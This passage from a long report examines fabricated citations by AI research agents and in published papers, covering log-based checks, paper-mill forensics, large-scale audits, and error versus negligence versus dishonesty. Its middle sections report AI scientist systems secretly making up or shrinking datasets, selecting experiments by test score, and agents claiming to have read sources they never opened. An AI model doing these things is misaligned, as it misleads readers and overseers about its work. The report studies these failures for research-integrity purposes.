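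The wording of the report matters too. If it had listed ten references without saying that the agent had read them, the log would contradict only the weaker assumption that writers consult what they cite. Fei and colleagues' Volkswagen report falls between a bare list and an explicit claim to have read the sources, because it described a page the agent had never opened as its "primary source".

### How often agents open what they cite

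Singha Roy and colleagues measured this for seven systems in October 2026. The table shows their results on 65 questions about AI research. Luna and Sol are OpenAI models, Sonnet and Opus are Anthropic models, and QUEST and DR Tulu are open research agents.

| System | Cited links that the system opened |
|---|---|
| QUEST | 217 of 294 (74%) |
| Sol 5.6 | 169 of 611 (28%) |
| Luna 5.6 | 95 of 496 (19%) |
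| Sonnet 5 | 34 of 1,458 (2%) |
| Opus 5.5 | 12 of 1,277 (1%) |
| DR Tulu | 5 of 1,082 (0.5%) |
| Gemini Deep Research | Not measurable |

Most of these systems' references would fall in the second class. In 45 of its 65 reports, Luna opened none of the pages it cited. It worked mainly from search extracts, which had a median length of 585 characters. Citing unopened sources is therefore normal for current agents and is weak evidence of dishonesty by itself. But if an agent claims to have read all its sources, that claim will often be false even if every reference is real.

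Short extracts can leave out the limits of a finding. Singha Roy and colleagues gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the documents each had cited and told them to keep their conclusions within the evidence. The share of main conclusions that lacked an important qualification, or had a worse fault, fell from 29 to 12 per cent for Luna and from 61 to 25 per cent for Sonnet 5. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with a human scorer about as well as a second human did.

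### What logs revealed about two AI scientists

Logs can also reveal things that a finished paper leaves out. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) audited AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, two systems that run machine learning experiments and write papers about them. According to Undark (2026), the company Sakana built AI Scientist v2, and the chip maker AMD developed Agent Laboratory with collaborators.

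Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University invented a task that could not have appeared in the systems' training data. A program had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. In each test, the researchers secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the labels used for scoring, so a program that learned the rule perfectly would score about 80 or 70 per cent. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test data for training or changed the experiment.

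Each system did 20 runs, and neither trained on the test data. But in one run Agent Laboratory used only part of its assigned dataset, and in another it made up a dataset, with a note in the log that this would allow faster training or prototyping. Neither paper disclosed the change. The run with the made-up dataset reported an accuracy of 66 per cent, below the 70 per cent expected of a perfect program, so the score would not have alerted a reader.

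AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the dataset in five runs. It reported 100 per cent accuracy in three of them and 97.5 per cent in a fourth. Its papers sometimes did not mention the change.

Both systems also tended to use test results to choose which experiment to pursue or report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five completed experiments and swapped the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment 49 per cent of the time, but never when the scores were in their original order. Agent Laboratory picked it 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent under the original order. Readers can't detect this selection in a paper that presents only the chosen experiment.

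Shah presented the work in May 2026 at the World Conferences on Research Integrity. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that both systems engaged in "making up data" and in p-hacking (running an experiment many times and reporting only the best outcome). NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* calls this misconduct. The paper describes how the systems created or cut down datasets, ran experiments on them and sometimes concealed this by omission. This is less extreme than inventing results, which "making up data" could suggest. The paper attributes the behaviour of AI Scientist v2 to internal scoring that favours quick ways to get high performance, and it doesn't establish an intention to deceive.

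Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect such flaws. They assembled 200 projects for each of four kinds of flaw, half with the flaw and half without. Given only the paper, the model was right 51 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. Given the log and code as well, it was right 74 per cent of the time. It then detected 78 per cent of the flawed projects but wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones. If one project in ten were flawed, about 22 per cent of its flags would be correct.

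The improvement may not carry over fully to naturally occurring flaws, because the researchers planted the rarer kinds by editing the code and log. Accuracy rose most for one of these, the use of test data in training, from 46 to 80 per cent. The experiment also added logs and code together, so the overall result doesn't show how much the logs helped on their own. Checking references against a log should be easier, because the checker only has to see whether the agent opened a particular page and doesn't have to judge experimental design.

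### What a log can miss

The main danger is that an incomplete log will lead the software to report that an agent never saw a work it did see. Gemini Deep Research gives outside users only the finished report and its links, so they can't check a log. Anthropic's search tool encrypts the page content it returns, so Sonnet 5 may have read much more of its sources than the 2 per cent it opened separately. OpenAI's log records some page openings inside the results of other actions, and Singha Roy and colleagues would have missed about three-quarters of all openings if they had counted only the actions labelled as openings.

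In some systems, the component that writes the report never opens any sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* examines a design in which the writer works from a plan, short research notes by subagents (other models that do part of the job) and a list of web addresses that the subagents have verified. The investigator needs the subagents' logs to determine what the whole system read. If a subagent's notes contain an invented reference and the writer copies it, the writer has made a false statement based on what looked like good evidence.

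When QUEST visits a page, a separate model reads it and passes on an extract chosen to suit QUEST's stated goal, so QUEST's 74 per cent overstates how much its main model read. In a long run, the software may also replace earlier pages with a summary to save space. The log still records that the agent opened a source, but the model may no longer have the text when it writes about it. An inaccurate summary could also lead the model to report that it had read something it had not.

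Both checks can be misleading when a paper is behind a paywall. The publisher may return a page with code 200 that contains only an abstract, so the link works and the log records that the agent opened it successfully. To support a claim that the agent read the full paper, the investigator has to look at the text the agent received.

Models can also cite real pages correctly without finding them in a search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found 8,930 links that ChatGPT cited but that did not appear in its search results. Of these, 89 per cent were live, and the check labelled only 1 per cent as invented, compared with 2 per cent of the links that did come from search results. Many of the unlisted links led to Wikipedia, whose addresses are easy to remember or guess. A reference missing from the log therefore still needs an existence or link check before anyone calls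 it fabricated.

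## What paper-mill forensics and audits of published papers contribute

Published papers come without a log of how they were produced, so research-fraud investigators have had to infer this from the finished text. They have found several useful signals, many of them in reference lists. More recently, researchers have audited millions of papers to estimate how often authors cite works that do not exist.

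### How a paper mill leaves traces

A paper mill produces fraudulent research papers and sells either the papers or places on their author lists. Anna Abalkina studied one Russian mill in *Publication and Collaboration Anomalies in Academic Papers Originating from a Paper Mill* (2023). She compared more than 1,000 of its advertisements with the published literature and linked over 400 papers to it. She valued the authorship places it offered between 2019 and 2021 at about 6.5 million US dollars.

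Writing an original paper for every customer would be expensive, so paper mills reuse material. They may fill in a template, changing only the gene or algorithm under study, or copy a published article and disguise the wording. Investigators look for traces of this reuse.

The best-known trace is the tortured phrase, an odd paraphrase of a standard term. Paraphrasing software replaces words with synonyms to hide copied text from plagiarism checkers, but it also alters technical terms that have only one accepted form. "Artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness", and "big data" becomes "colossal information". Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov described the practice in a 2021 preprint, *Tortured Phrases*. Naddaf and Quill reported that the dental journal cited this preprint in garbled form.

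The three researchers then built the Problematic Paper Screener, which they described in 2022. It searches the literature for known tortured phrases and for wording typical of programs that generate nonsense papers. People then read the flagged papers and post their findings on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. One odd phrase might come from a poor translation, so a paper with several is much more suspicious.

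Tortured phrases are unlikely to be much use for catching research agents. "Artificial intelligence" is so common in a language model's training data that the model can reproduce the term correctly even when paraphrasing. Chatbots can leave a different trace. In 2023 Cabanac found published papers containing "Regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button, which their authors had evidently copied along with the answer. An agent that writes its report straight to a file wouldn't leave that trace either.

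### Signals in the reference list

**References to retracted work.** The Screener's Feet of Clay detector lists papers that cite retracted articles. A mill's papers often cite other unreliable papers, some of which are later retracted. But an honest author may have cited an article before its retraction, or may be criticising it. The retraction date therefore matters, as it does for an agent, which can only know about retractions that were public when it ran.

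Papers that a mill sells from one template may have nearly the same reference list. Two legitimate papers on the same narrow subject will also share many references, so overlap alone proves little. A shared misprint, or a long run of references unrelated to the paper's subject, is stronger evidence of copying.

Matching text can also suggest that a reference is genuine, because real references have usually appeared word for word in other papers, whereas an invented one may match only in fragments. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, runs submissions through plagiarism software and checks by hand any references that only partly match published bibliographies. She told Naddaf and Quill that she had rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

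Universities often judge researchers by how many citations they have, so some researchers buy them. In *Google Scholar Is Manipulatable*, Ibrahim, Liu, Zaki and Rahwan (2024) posed as a fictional scientist and bought 50 citations for $300. Investigators can look for citations that repeatedly benefit the same few people and point to real papers with little relevance to the text, since bought citations usually do both. Agents also cite irrelevant papers, as *BizSage* found, but usually nobody has paid for those citations. Poor searching is a more likely cause, unless the agent was following instructions from its operator or a web page to promote someone's work.

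**References only in metadata.** A journal that registers an article with Crossref can also send a machine-readable list of the article's references. In *Sneaked References* (2024), Besançon, Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov compared these lists with the articles. For three journals from one publisher, at least 9 per cent of the registered references did not appear in the articles, and most of these extra references benefited two authors. People reading the articles would not see them, but websites that count citations from Crossref's data would include them. The same comparison works on any system that produces both a readable report and a separate data file of its sources, though a mismatch may only be a software fault.

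### A false reference that spread by accident

These signals can suggest fraud where there is none. Many of Elsevier's instructions for authors used to show the correct format with this reference: Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, "The art of writing a scientific article", *Journal of Scientific Communications*, 2000. Neither the article nor the journal exists. The statistician Pieter Kroonenberg noticed that people were citing it anyway, and Anne-Wil Harzing investigated in *The Mystery of the Phantom Reference* (2017). She found nearly 400 papers that cited it, about 90 per cent of them conference papers. Nearly two-thirds of the conference papers had appeared in Elsevier's conference series, Procedia.

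Authors most likely wrote their papers in a template and forgot to delete the sample reference. Nobody stood to gain from the citations, since the sample reference's supposed authors had no careers to advance. The case shows that hundreds of papers can share the same fabricated reference without any of their authors intending to deceive. An investigator would be right to infer a common source, which in this case was a set of formatting instructions.

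Databases can spread false references in the same way. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a Google Scholar entry for a nonexistent paper, "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly presented at a 2024 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). At least two later papers cite it. They also found a wrong arXiv number that had spread to hundreds of citations. An author could have copied either reference without using a language model. If an agent copied one, its log would show the source.

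### Zhao and colleagues' estimate from 111 million references

Zhao and colleagues estimated how many references are fabricated without deciding whether any particular reference is fabricated. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science), and from a 10 per cent sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles.

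Software searched a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex for the titles and found 95.1 per cent. GPT-4o-mini then removed references to news stories and other non-academic sources and corrected titles the software had extracted badly. Another search left 1.54 per cent of references unmatched. The last step was a search of Google Scholar.

Some genuine references fail such a search, and some did before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the unmatched rate in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, as a baseline and counted only the excess over it. Suppose that 3 in every 1,000 references were unmatched in November 2022 and 7 in 1,000 in August 2025. The estimated fabrication rate would then be 4 in 1,000, or about 4,000 fabrications in a month with a million references. The actual calculation also compares references to the same journals over time, so that a shift towards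 citing obscure journals isn't counted as fabrication.

In the example, the method predicts that about four in seven of the unmatched references from August 2025 are fabricated, which people can check by hand. Eight students searched for 100 unmatched references from each collection without using language models, and their results broadly agreed with the method's predictions.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central and 1.91 per cent on SSRN. That amounts to about 12,700 fabricated references in one month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central (a figure that Zhao and colleagues must have scaled up from their sample). They estimate 146,932 for the whole of 2025, but this number is less precise than it looks, because they had no data for the last four months and projected them from an exponential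 growth curve.

The main weakness is the assumption that nothing else made references harder to match after 2022. Databases had only months to add works cited in 2025, compared with years for those cited in 2022. This delay may have raised the latest figures, though it can't easily explain why the steep rise began in mid-2024. More output from paper mills could also have contributed. But fields with more signs of AI-written text had higher rates (a correlation of 0.44), which suggests that language models are a major cause.

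Other choices make the estimate too low. The Google Scholar step accepts a title as genuine if it has a citation-only entry with at least three citations. "The art of writing a scientific article" would pass, and so would the nonexistent paper with 43 citations that Tay examined. This rule avoids counting real works that are not online as fabricated, but it also misses the fabrications that are cited most often.

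### Thinly spread fabrication

Zhao and colleagues found fabricated references spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few very bad ones. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10 per cent of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The other three collections showed the same pattern, although on SSRN the share with at least half unmatched rose by 2 points. We might expect more concentration if paper mills or a few reckless authors were responsible for most fabricated references.

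This suggests that many authors accept a few suggestions from a language model without checking them. It doesn't rule out mills, because a mill that used a chatbot for its bibliographies could also produce papers with one or two fabrications each. The authors were also fairly inexperienced. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained fabricated references had published 62 per cent fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers without them. By 2025 the gap in output had largely closed. Both facts fit newcomers who have started either to write with AI or to buy papers.

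Quality control catches only some fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79 per cent of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check bibliographies. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and estimate that 85 per cent of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

### The Lancet audit of biomedical papers

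In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and colleagues (2026) tried to identify individual fabrications in nearly 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. These papers contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million had an identifier from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The team excluded the other 23 per cent, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026).

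CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, explains the method. Software looked up the record for each identifier and compared it with the reference. If they disagreed, it filtered out harmless differences, then searched PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar for the remaining works. It classed a reference as an error if it found the work in any of them, and as fabricated if it didn't.

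The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, apparently by mistake.) In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the share had risen to one in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (about seven weeks of data) it was one in 277. The rate of fabricated references grew slightly faster, from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 57 in early 2026.

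Precision was 91 per cent in a check of 500 records, so about 3,700 of the 4,046 are probably fabricated. Nobody measured recall, as Practical Neurology notes, so we don't know how many fabrications the software missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its AI-assisted method.

Here too, most of the papers (2,564 of 2,810) had only one or two fabricated references. One exception was a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. All 18 were on the paper's narrow subject and attributed to real urologists.

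One cluster did look like the work of a paper mill. The same two people were the core authors of 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, which together contained 15 fabricated references. The papers' subjects included gene-editing diagnostics, AI-designed vaccines, and gut bacteria, which would be an unusual range for two researchers in a surgical journal. The fabricated references suggested a mill only in combination with the repeated authors and the unlikely mix of subjects.

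At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 per cent of the affected papers, so a detector that looks for retracted papers would have missed nearly all of them.

### Audits of computer science conferences

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three major computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025, including their workshops. Software flagged references that seemed to cite an arXiv or ACL paper but had no closely matching title in four databases. They then checked the flagged papers by hand, stopping at the first false reference in each. They found false references in 20 papers from 2024 (0.3 per cent) and 275 from 2025 (2.6 per cent). At EMNLP 2025, the last of the six conferences, the share was 3.7 per cent.

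They also found that several flags in one paper are much more telling than one:

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed false reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 5% |
| 2 | 526 | 14% |
| 3 | 91 | 41% |
| 4 or more | 77 | 77% |

A paper with more flags has more chances to contain a false reference, so some increase is inevitable. But if every flag were only as likely to be right as a lone flag (5.5 per cent), 20 per cent of papers with exactly four flags would contain a false reference. The actual figure was 61 per cent, so false references evidently cluster in the same papers more than false alarms do. The rule is less useful for lists full of books or regional journals, where many genuine references are flagged together. It also misses many cases, since two-thirds of the papers with false references had only one or two flags.

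GPTZero found similar problems at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reporting 100 hallucinated references in papers accepted for 2025. *Hallucination Detector* (2026), a paper about another checking tool, says that GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers. Ansari counted 53 affected papers, about 1.1 per cent of those scanned. Of these, 49 had one or two false references, and the worst had 13. Ansari infers that most of the authors used AI only to fill gaps or polish their references and that a few relied on it throughout. This is plausible, but the number of false references in a paper can't show how its authors used AI.

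For ICLR 2026, GPTZero screened submissions instead of accepted papers. According to Naddaf and Quill, it examined more than 700,000 references and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. The organisers rejected those with confirmed hallucinations but would not say how many.

The numbers are much smaller in computing education but are also rising. *Testing Our Foundations* found that hallucinated references at the field's largest conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, spread over seven publications.

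### Why the estimates differ

The results are hard to compare because some are shares of references and others are shares of papers. The table gives the figures closest to the end of 2025.

| Audit | Material | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central sample, August 2025 | Unmatched titles above the 2022 rate | 0.27% of references |
| *Fabricated citations* | PubMed Central, end of 2025 | Works found nowhere, among references with a PubMed identifier | About 0.013% of references |
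| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications from five publishers, 2025 | Invalid references confirmed by hand in the 100 most suspicious publications | At least 1.6% of publications |
| Sakai and colleagues | EMNLP 2025 | Works that do not exist, or similar works with at least two wrong details | 3.7% of papers |
| GPTZero | NeurIPS 2025 | References it judged hallucinated | 1.1% of papers |

The first two rows cover the same archive at about the same time, but one rate is 20 times the other. The 0.013 per cent rate is converted from the published 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, assuming the audit's average of 39 checked references per paper.

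Much of this gap probably comes from the 23 per cent of references that the Lancet audit excluded for lacking a PubMed identifier. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article pointed out that authors seldom supply these identifiers. Publishers or PubMed Central usually add them by matching each reference to a real record. An invented work has no record, so it should get an identifier only when the matching goes wrong.

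A rough calculation shows that this explanation is possible. Suppose 770 of 1,000 references have an identifier. At Zhao and colleagues' rate, 2.7 of the 1,000 are fabricated, while the Lancet audit would find about 0.1 among the 770. The other 2.6 would have to be among the 230 without identifiers, a fabrication rate of about 1.1 per cent, which is high but believable. Some of the gap must also come from the methods, since Zhao and colleagues count every unexplained failure above the baseline, while the Lancet audit requires a reference to fail a series of tests.

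The choice of definition matters even within one conference. GPTZero's examples include a reference to "WebVoyager" by "John Doe and Jane Smith". WebVoyager is a real paper by other people, so the reference is badly damaged but the work is not invented. Russinovich and colleagues checked the same conference, NeurIPS, and concluded that about one paper in 20 had at least two likely hallucinations, more than four times GPTZero's share of papers with even one. They also counted badly wrong author lists, so the difference probably depends more on how strictly each team confirmed its cases than on definitions.

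Computer science and social science have higher rates of false references than biomedicine, and submissions should have more than published papers because editors remove some. Naddaf and Quill extrapolated their result to the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025 and estimated that more than 110,000 have invalid references. The true number is probably higher, because their sample came from five large publishers with good resources for checking and they examined only the 100 most suspicious publications.

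All these audits report a rise in fabricated references or are consistent with one, and the rise is better established than any single estimate of the rate. None measures the error rate of research agents, because published papers contain only the fabricated references that authors, editors and reviewers failed to remove, and nobody knows how many of those came from an agent, a chatbot or a person.

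### What a repeated fake means

If two papers by unconnected authors cite the same nonexistent work, an investigator of human fraud would suspect that one copied from the other or that both came from the same supplier. But two language models trained on similar text, or two runs of one model, may also produce the same plausible but false citation independently.

The nonexistent paper that Tay examined is a good test because so many people have cited it. "Education Governance and Datafication" is attributed to Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva, real scholars who have written together on related subjects. Williamson traced its spread through Google Scholar in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* (2026). Dirk Spennemann then examined 137 papers in *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (2026). The false references recombined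 real authors, journals, dates and keywords, and nearly 30 per cent of cases were duplicates.

Spennemann also had AI write ten essays on the same subject. Of their references, 9.2 per cent were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the phantom. We can't tell from the match alone whether the model made it up again from the same associations, learned it from papers that cite it, or found it in a web search. When Spennemann asked ChatGPT how it generates references, it described rebuilding them from learned patterns. This agrees with other evidence, but a model's description of how it works is weak evidence by itself.

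Xu and colleagues found that invented references recur far less often than real ones. An invented reference probably recurs when its subject is narrow and strongly associated with a few names, or when enough published papers already cite it.

Invented people also recur. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) found the names Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen together on seven independently produced AI-generated pages, including fiction, healthcare and academic material. Some invented researchers have ResearchGate pages listing collaborators whose names are typical of different companies' models. A repeated name is therefore a useful sign of AI writing but poor evidence that two texts have the same author.

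Placeholder names can be useful in the same way. The reader who commented on Retraction Watch's article searched registered reference lists for works by both "Doe J" and "Smith J" and reported more than 300 suspicious articles. Some of these may cite real people called Doe and Smith, so each one needs checking.

Repetition also affects how an evaluator should count an agent's errors. If an agent cites the same phantom reference in 20 reports, it may be repeating one learned mistake. The evaluator can check the logs to see whether the agent copied the reference from a search result each time.

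The table lists the main signals and how well each one carries over from human fraud to research agents.

| Signal | What it detects in human fraud | What it assumes | Does it carry over to agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortured phrases | Copied text disguised with paraphrasing software | The software doesn't recognise technical terms | Hardly; language models know the standard terms |
| References to retracted work | Papers that rest on discredited research | The retraction was public when the author wrote | Yes, as a test of care; compare the retraction date with the run |
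| Reused reference lists | Papers from one template or supplier | Independent authors would choose and format references differently | Weakly; runs of one model with one search tool may choose the same sources |
| Irrelevant citations to the same few people | Bought citations | Someone benefits and has paid | Partly; poor searching is a likelier cause unless someone told the agent to promote the work |
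| References only in metadata | Inflated citation counts | The registered list should match the printed one | Yes, if the system produces both a report and a source file; software faults can also cause mismatches |
| The same fabricated reference in several papers | Copying or a shared supplier | Two authors would not invent the same work independently | Yes, but it may indicate shared training data or a contaminated database |
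| Several unmatched references in one paper | Careless or wholesale fabrication | False alarms seldom cluster | Yes, except where databases cover the subject poorly |
| Unmatched references above an earlier baseline | A rise in fabrication across a whole literature | Other causes of failed matches stay constant | Yes, for comparing versions of an agent on the same tasks; it cannot identify individual fabrications |

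## Error, negligence or dishonesty

In the imagined report on street trees and heatwaves, the agent claimed to have read ten studies in full, but study 10 appeared in neither the agent's log nor any database. Suppose a librarian has since checked the journal's own contents pages and confirmed that the study does not exist. The reference is then fabricated, but we still have to decide what kind of fault it is. We can judge a false statement by at least four standards, and our verdict on study 10 can depend on which one we use.

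### Four ways to judge study 10

People usually understand a lie to be an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) point out that this definition is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what, if anything, the model believes. They expect that a good method would attribute a belief to an AI system only if the belief predicts what the system does when it is working well and corresponds naturally to the computations behind its behaviour. Study 10 is a lie only if the agent believed, in that sense, that the study did not exist.

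An agent might have no view on whether study 10 exists but still recognize that it never opened the study. If it then claims to have read the study, it is lying about what it read but not about whether the study exists.

Deception means causing a false belief in order to achieve something, and it doesn't require the speaker to disbelieve the statement. Evans and colleagues define an AI lie, which is closer to deception in this sense, as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They apply this definition by considering how the statement would change in slightly different circumstances. Suppose that over many runs of the street-tree task, the agent lists ten studies when the user asks for ten and seven when the user asks for seven, however many real studies its searches find. The request then explains the references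 better than the literature does.

This pattern would be only weak evidence of deception, since an agent that misremembers and follows instructions would also produce it. What benefits a model is also debatable, but the most natural candidate is whatever its training rewarded, such as a report that looks well sourced to a grader.

A speaker may also not care whether a statement is true, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt argues that a liar misrepresents the facts and his own beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is trying to do. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells the people of a town that they make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether it's true.

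Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this idea to ChatGPT in 2024. As Fisher recounts, they define bullshit as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. It is "hard" if the speaker also intends to mislead the audience about its agenda, and "soft" otherwise. A model without mental states has no attitude to the truth, so on their account it produces at least soft bullshit. Fisher objects that such a model may not be saying anything. Wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", but it isn't telling anyone to be quiet, and it says nothing whose truth it could be indifferent to.

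Fisher's own version avoids the problem by defining bullshit without reference to mental states. Under this definition, a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and whether it makes that assessment depends on how its developers built it. In October 2023, ChatGPT responded to a prompt about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond with a detailed account that included his good-natured smile as he emerged. In November, it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspected that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers, though two replies are too few to rule out chance.

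Fisher's version is more useful for judging references. If everything a language model writes is bullshit, then the references to studies 1 and 10 are equally bullshit, even though the agent read study 1 and made up study 10. Fisher's version lets us ask whether the agent looked for study 10 before citing it, which we can check in the log. We can't tell from the log whether the model assessed the reference internally. Some models seem to do something like this, since Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests for biomedical references it received.

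Evans and colleagues recommend that AI systems be held to a standard of avoiding negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Whether a statement is negligent depends on what information the system had, what AI systems of the time can do, and how much certainty the subject requires. It doesn't depend on why the system made the statement, so the standard requires no theory of belief or intention.

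Study 10 clearly meets this standard. The agent had a search tool, and a search for the exact title would have found nothing. Current agents can run such a search and treat an empty result as a reason for doubt. A 2021 chatbot without a search tool could not have done this, so the same reference from it would be harder to call negligent.

Strictly, Evans and colleagues also want to penalise statements that were likely to be false, even if they turn out to be true. If an agent writes ten obscure references from memory without checking them, and one happens to match a real paper, the agent was as careless about that one as about the other nine.

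They prefer this to a standard of honesty, which requires only that a system not assert things it does not believe. A system could meet that standard by becoming deluded. If training rewards long reference lists and penalises only the references a model doubts, the model may learn to stop doubting them.

### From a false reference to a charge of dishonesty

Most people would reserve the word "dishonest" for something worse than negligence. The argument that a fabricated reference deserves it runs as follows:

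- A reference asserts that a source exists and that the writer consulted it.
- The agent had no such source.
- It could have checked, or admitted that it had not.
- It presented the reference without a warning.
- Therefore, the reference was dishonest.

The claim about what a writer asserts by giving a reference holds for most research reports. Fisher treats a model's output as true or false when it responds to a request for facts. A user who asks for a report with references is making such a request, unlike one who asks for sample references to test a citation format. It is less certain that the writer also claims to have consulted the source, because scholars often cite works they haven't read and most current agents cite pages they have seen only in search results. This doubt doesn't apply to the street-tree report, which states that the agent read all ten studies.

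The log is the main evidence of whether the agent had a source. But the agent might have had a source that was itself wrong, such as a database entry for a nonexistent paper or a note from a subagent. Evans and colleagues don't count a statement as negligent if the system had good reason to trust whatever misled it. If another AI system misled it, that system may have been the negligent one.

Error, negligence and dishonesty are harder to tell apart when a team of agents writes the report. Evans and colleagues compare such a team to a company whose spokesperson sincerely says something that other staff know to be false. The spokesperson hasn't lied, though we might say that the company has. The same is true of a writing agent that copies a subagent's invented reference. Evans and colleagues argue that, under a standard of truthfulness, we can still hold the developer to account if the system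 as a whole could clearly have avoided the falsehood.

An agent with a search tool could usually have checked its citations, as three leading models did when researchers gave them a tool for testing web addresses. A model without tools can still express doubt or decline to answer, unless the task prevents it. One test of paper recommendations used an output format that didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer, and whoever designs such a task shares the blame for the result. Some models may also be unable to use a checking tool properly. GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, which would look brazen in a person but may be incompetence in a small model.

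Evans and colleagues argue that a falsehood is much less severe if the system states its uncertainty. If a note beside study 10 had said that the agent recalled the title from memory and could not confirm it, the reader would have known exactly what to check. A general notice that AI can make mistakes would not have distinguished study 10 from the other nine, and neither would the same caveat on every reference. Evans and colleagues also worry that users would come to ignore such caveats, as they ignore terms of service.

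Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. A professor might write a reading list from memory, headed "articles I have found useful", and send it out without checking it. The professor is sure of every item, but one is a blend of two real articles. By including it, the professor asserts that the article exists and that they have read it. The article does not exist, the professor could have looked it up, and the list contains no warning. We would call the professor careless rather than dishonest, because they believed the article was real.

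The four premises therefore establish negligence. To establish dishonesty, we also need evidence that the agent internally represented study 10 as invented or unverified, in some sense we can test. Claiming to have read the study is closer to dishonesty than claiming that it exists, because people are seldom sincerely wrong about what they read in full an hour ago. But an agent could be sincerely wrong about this if its software had replaced the pages it read with an inaccurate summary.

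### Intentions, expectations and responsibility

Some people reject any charge of dishonesty because, they argue, language models have no intentions. If models have no intentions, they cannot lie in the ordinary sense or meet Frankfurt's full definition of bullshit, which includes an intention to hide what one is doing. They can still be negligent, and they can still meet Evans and colleagues' test for deception, which looks only at whether statements follow the facts or the speaker's benefit. But that test applies to models partly because it redefines deception. An evaluator who reports that an agent "lied" in this sense should explain the definition, because most readers will assume that the agent knew the truth.

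Another defence is that users know models make mistakes. Evans and colleagues accepted a version of this for GPT-3, which was wrong so often that most people knew not to trust it. The defence weakens as models improve. A sensible reader won't rely on an agent that invents half its references, but may reasonably stop checking one that invents only 1 in 200. Yet at that rate, a report with 50 references has about a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one fabrication, assuming that the errors are independent. Resnik and Hosseini (2026), in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, note that the reader can identify it only by comparing the model's answer with outside evidence.

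Deciding who is responsible for a false reference does not settle what kind of falsehood it is. Evans and colleagues hold the developer responsible for a negligent falsehood if the system does not reliably aim at truth, or the user if the user caused it to say something untrue. Developers do bear some of the blame if they train and test models in ways that reward guessing. But an employee's fraud is still fraud even if a court makes the employer pay for it. The developer also needs to know which kind of falsehood it is, because carelessness and knowing fabrication probably have different remedies. A compulsory existence check might fix carelessness, whereas a model that knowingly invents references might look for ways to pass the check.

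### How institutions judge people who submit invented references

Universities, journals and courts also have to classify invented references, though they judge the people who submitted them rather than the models that wrote them.

In the United States, biomedical research with funding from the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH), falls under a regulation on research misconduct. ORI (2025), the Office of Research Integrity, oversees it, and the current version applies to allegations that institutions receive from 1 January 2026. It defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and excludes honest error and differences of opinion. A finding requires a significant departure from accepted practice and evidence that makes misconduct more likely than not. The person must also have acted in one of three ways:

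- intentionally, which means with the aim of carrying out the act;
- knowingly, which means with awareness of the act;
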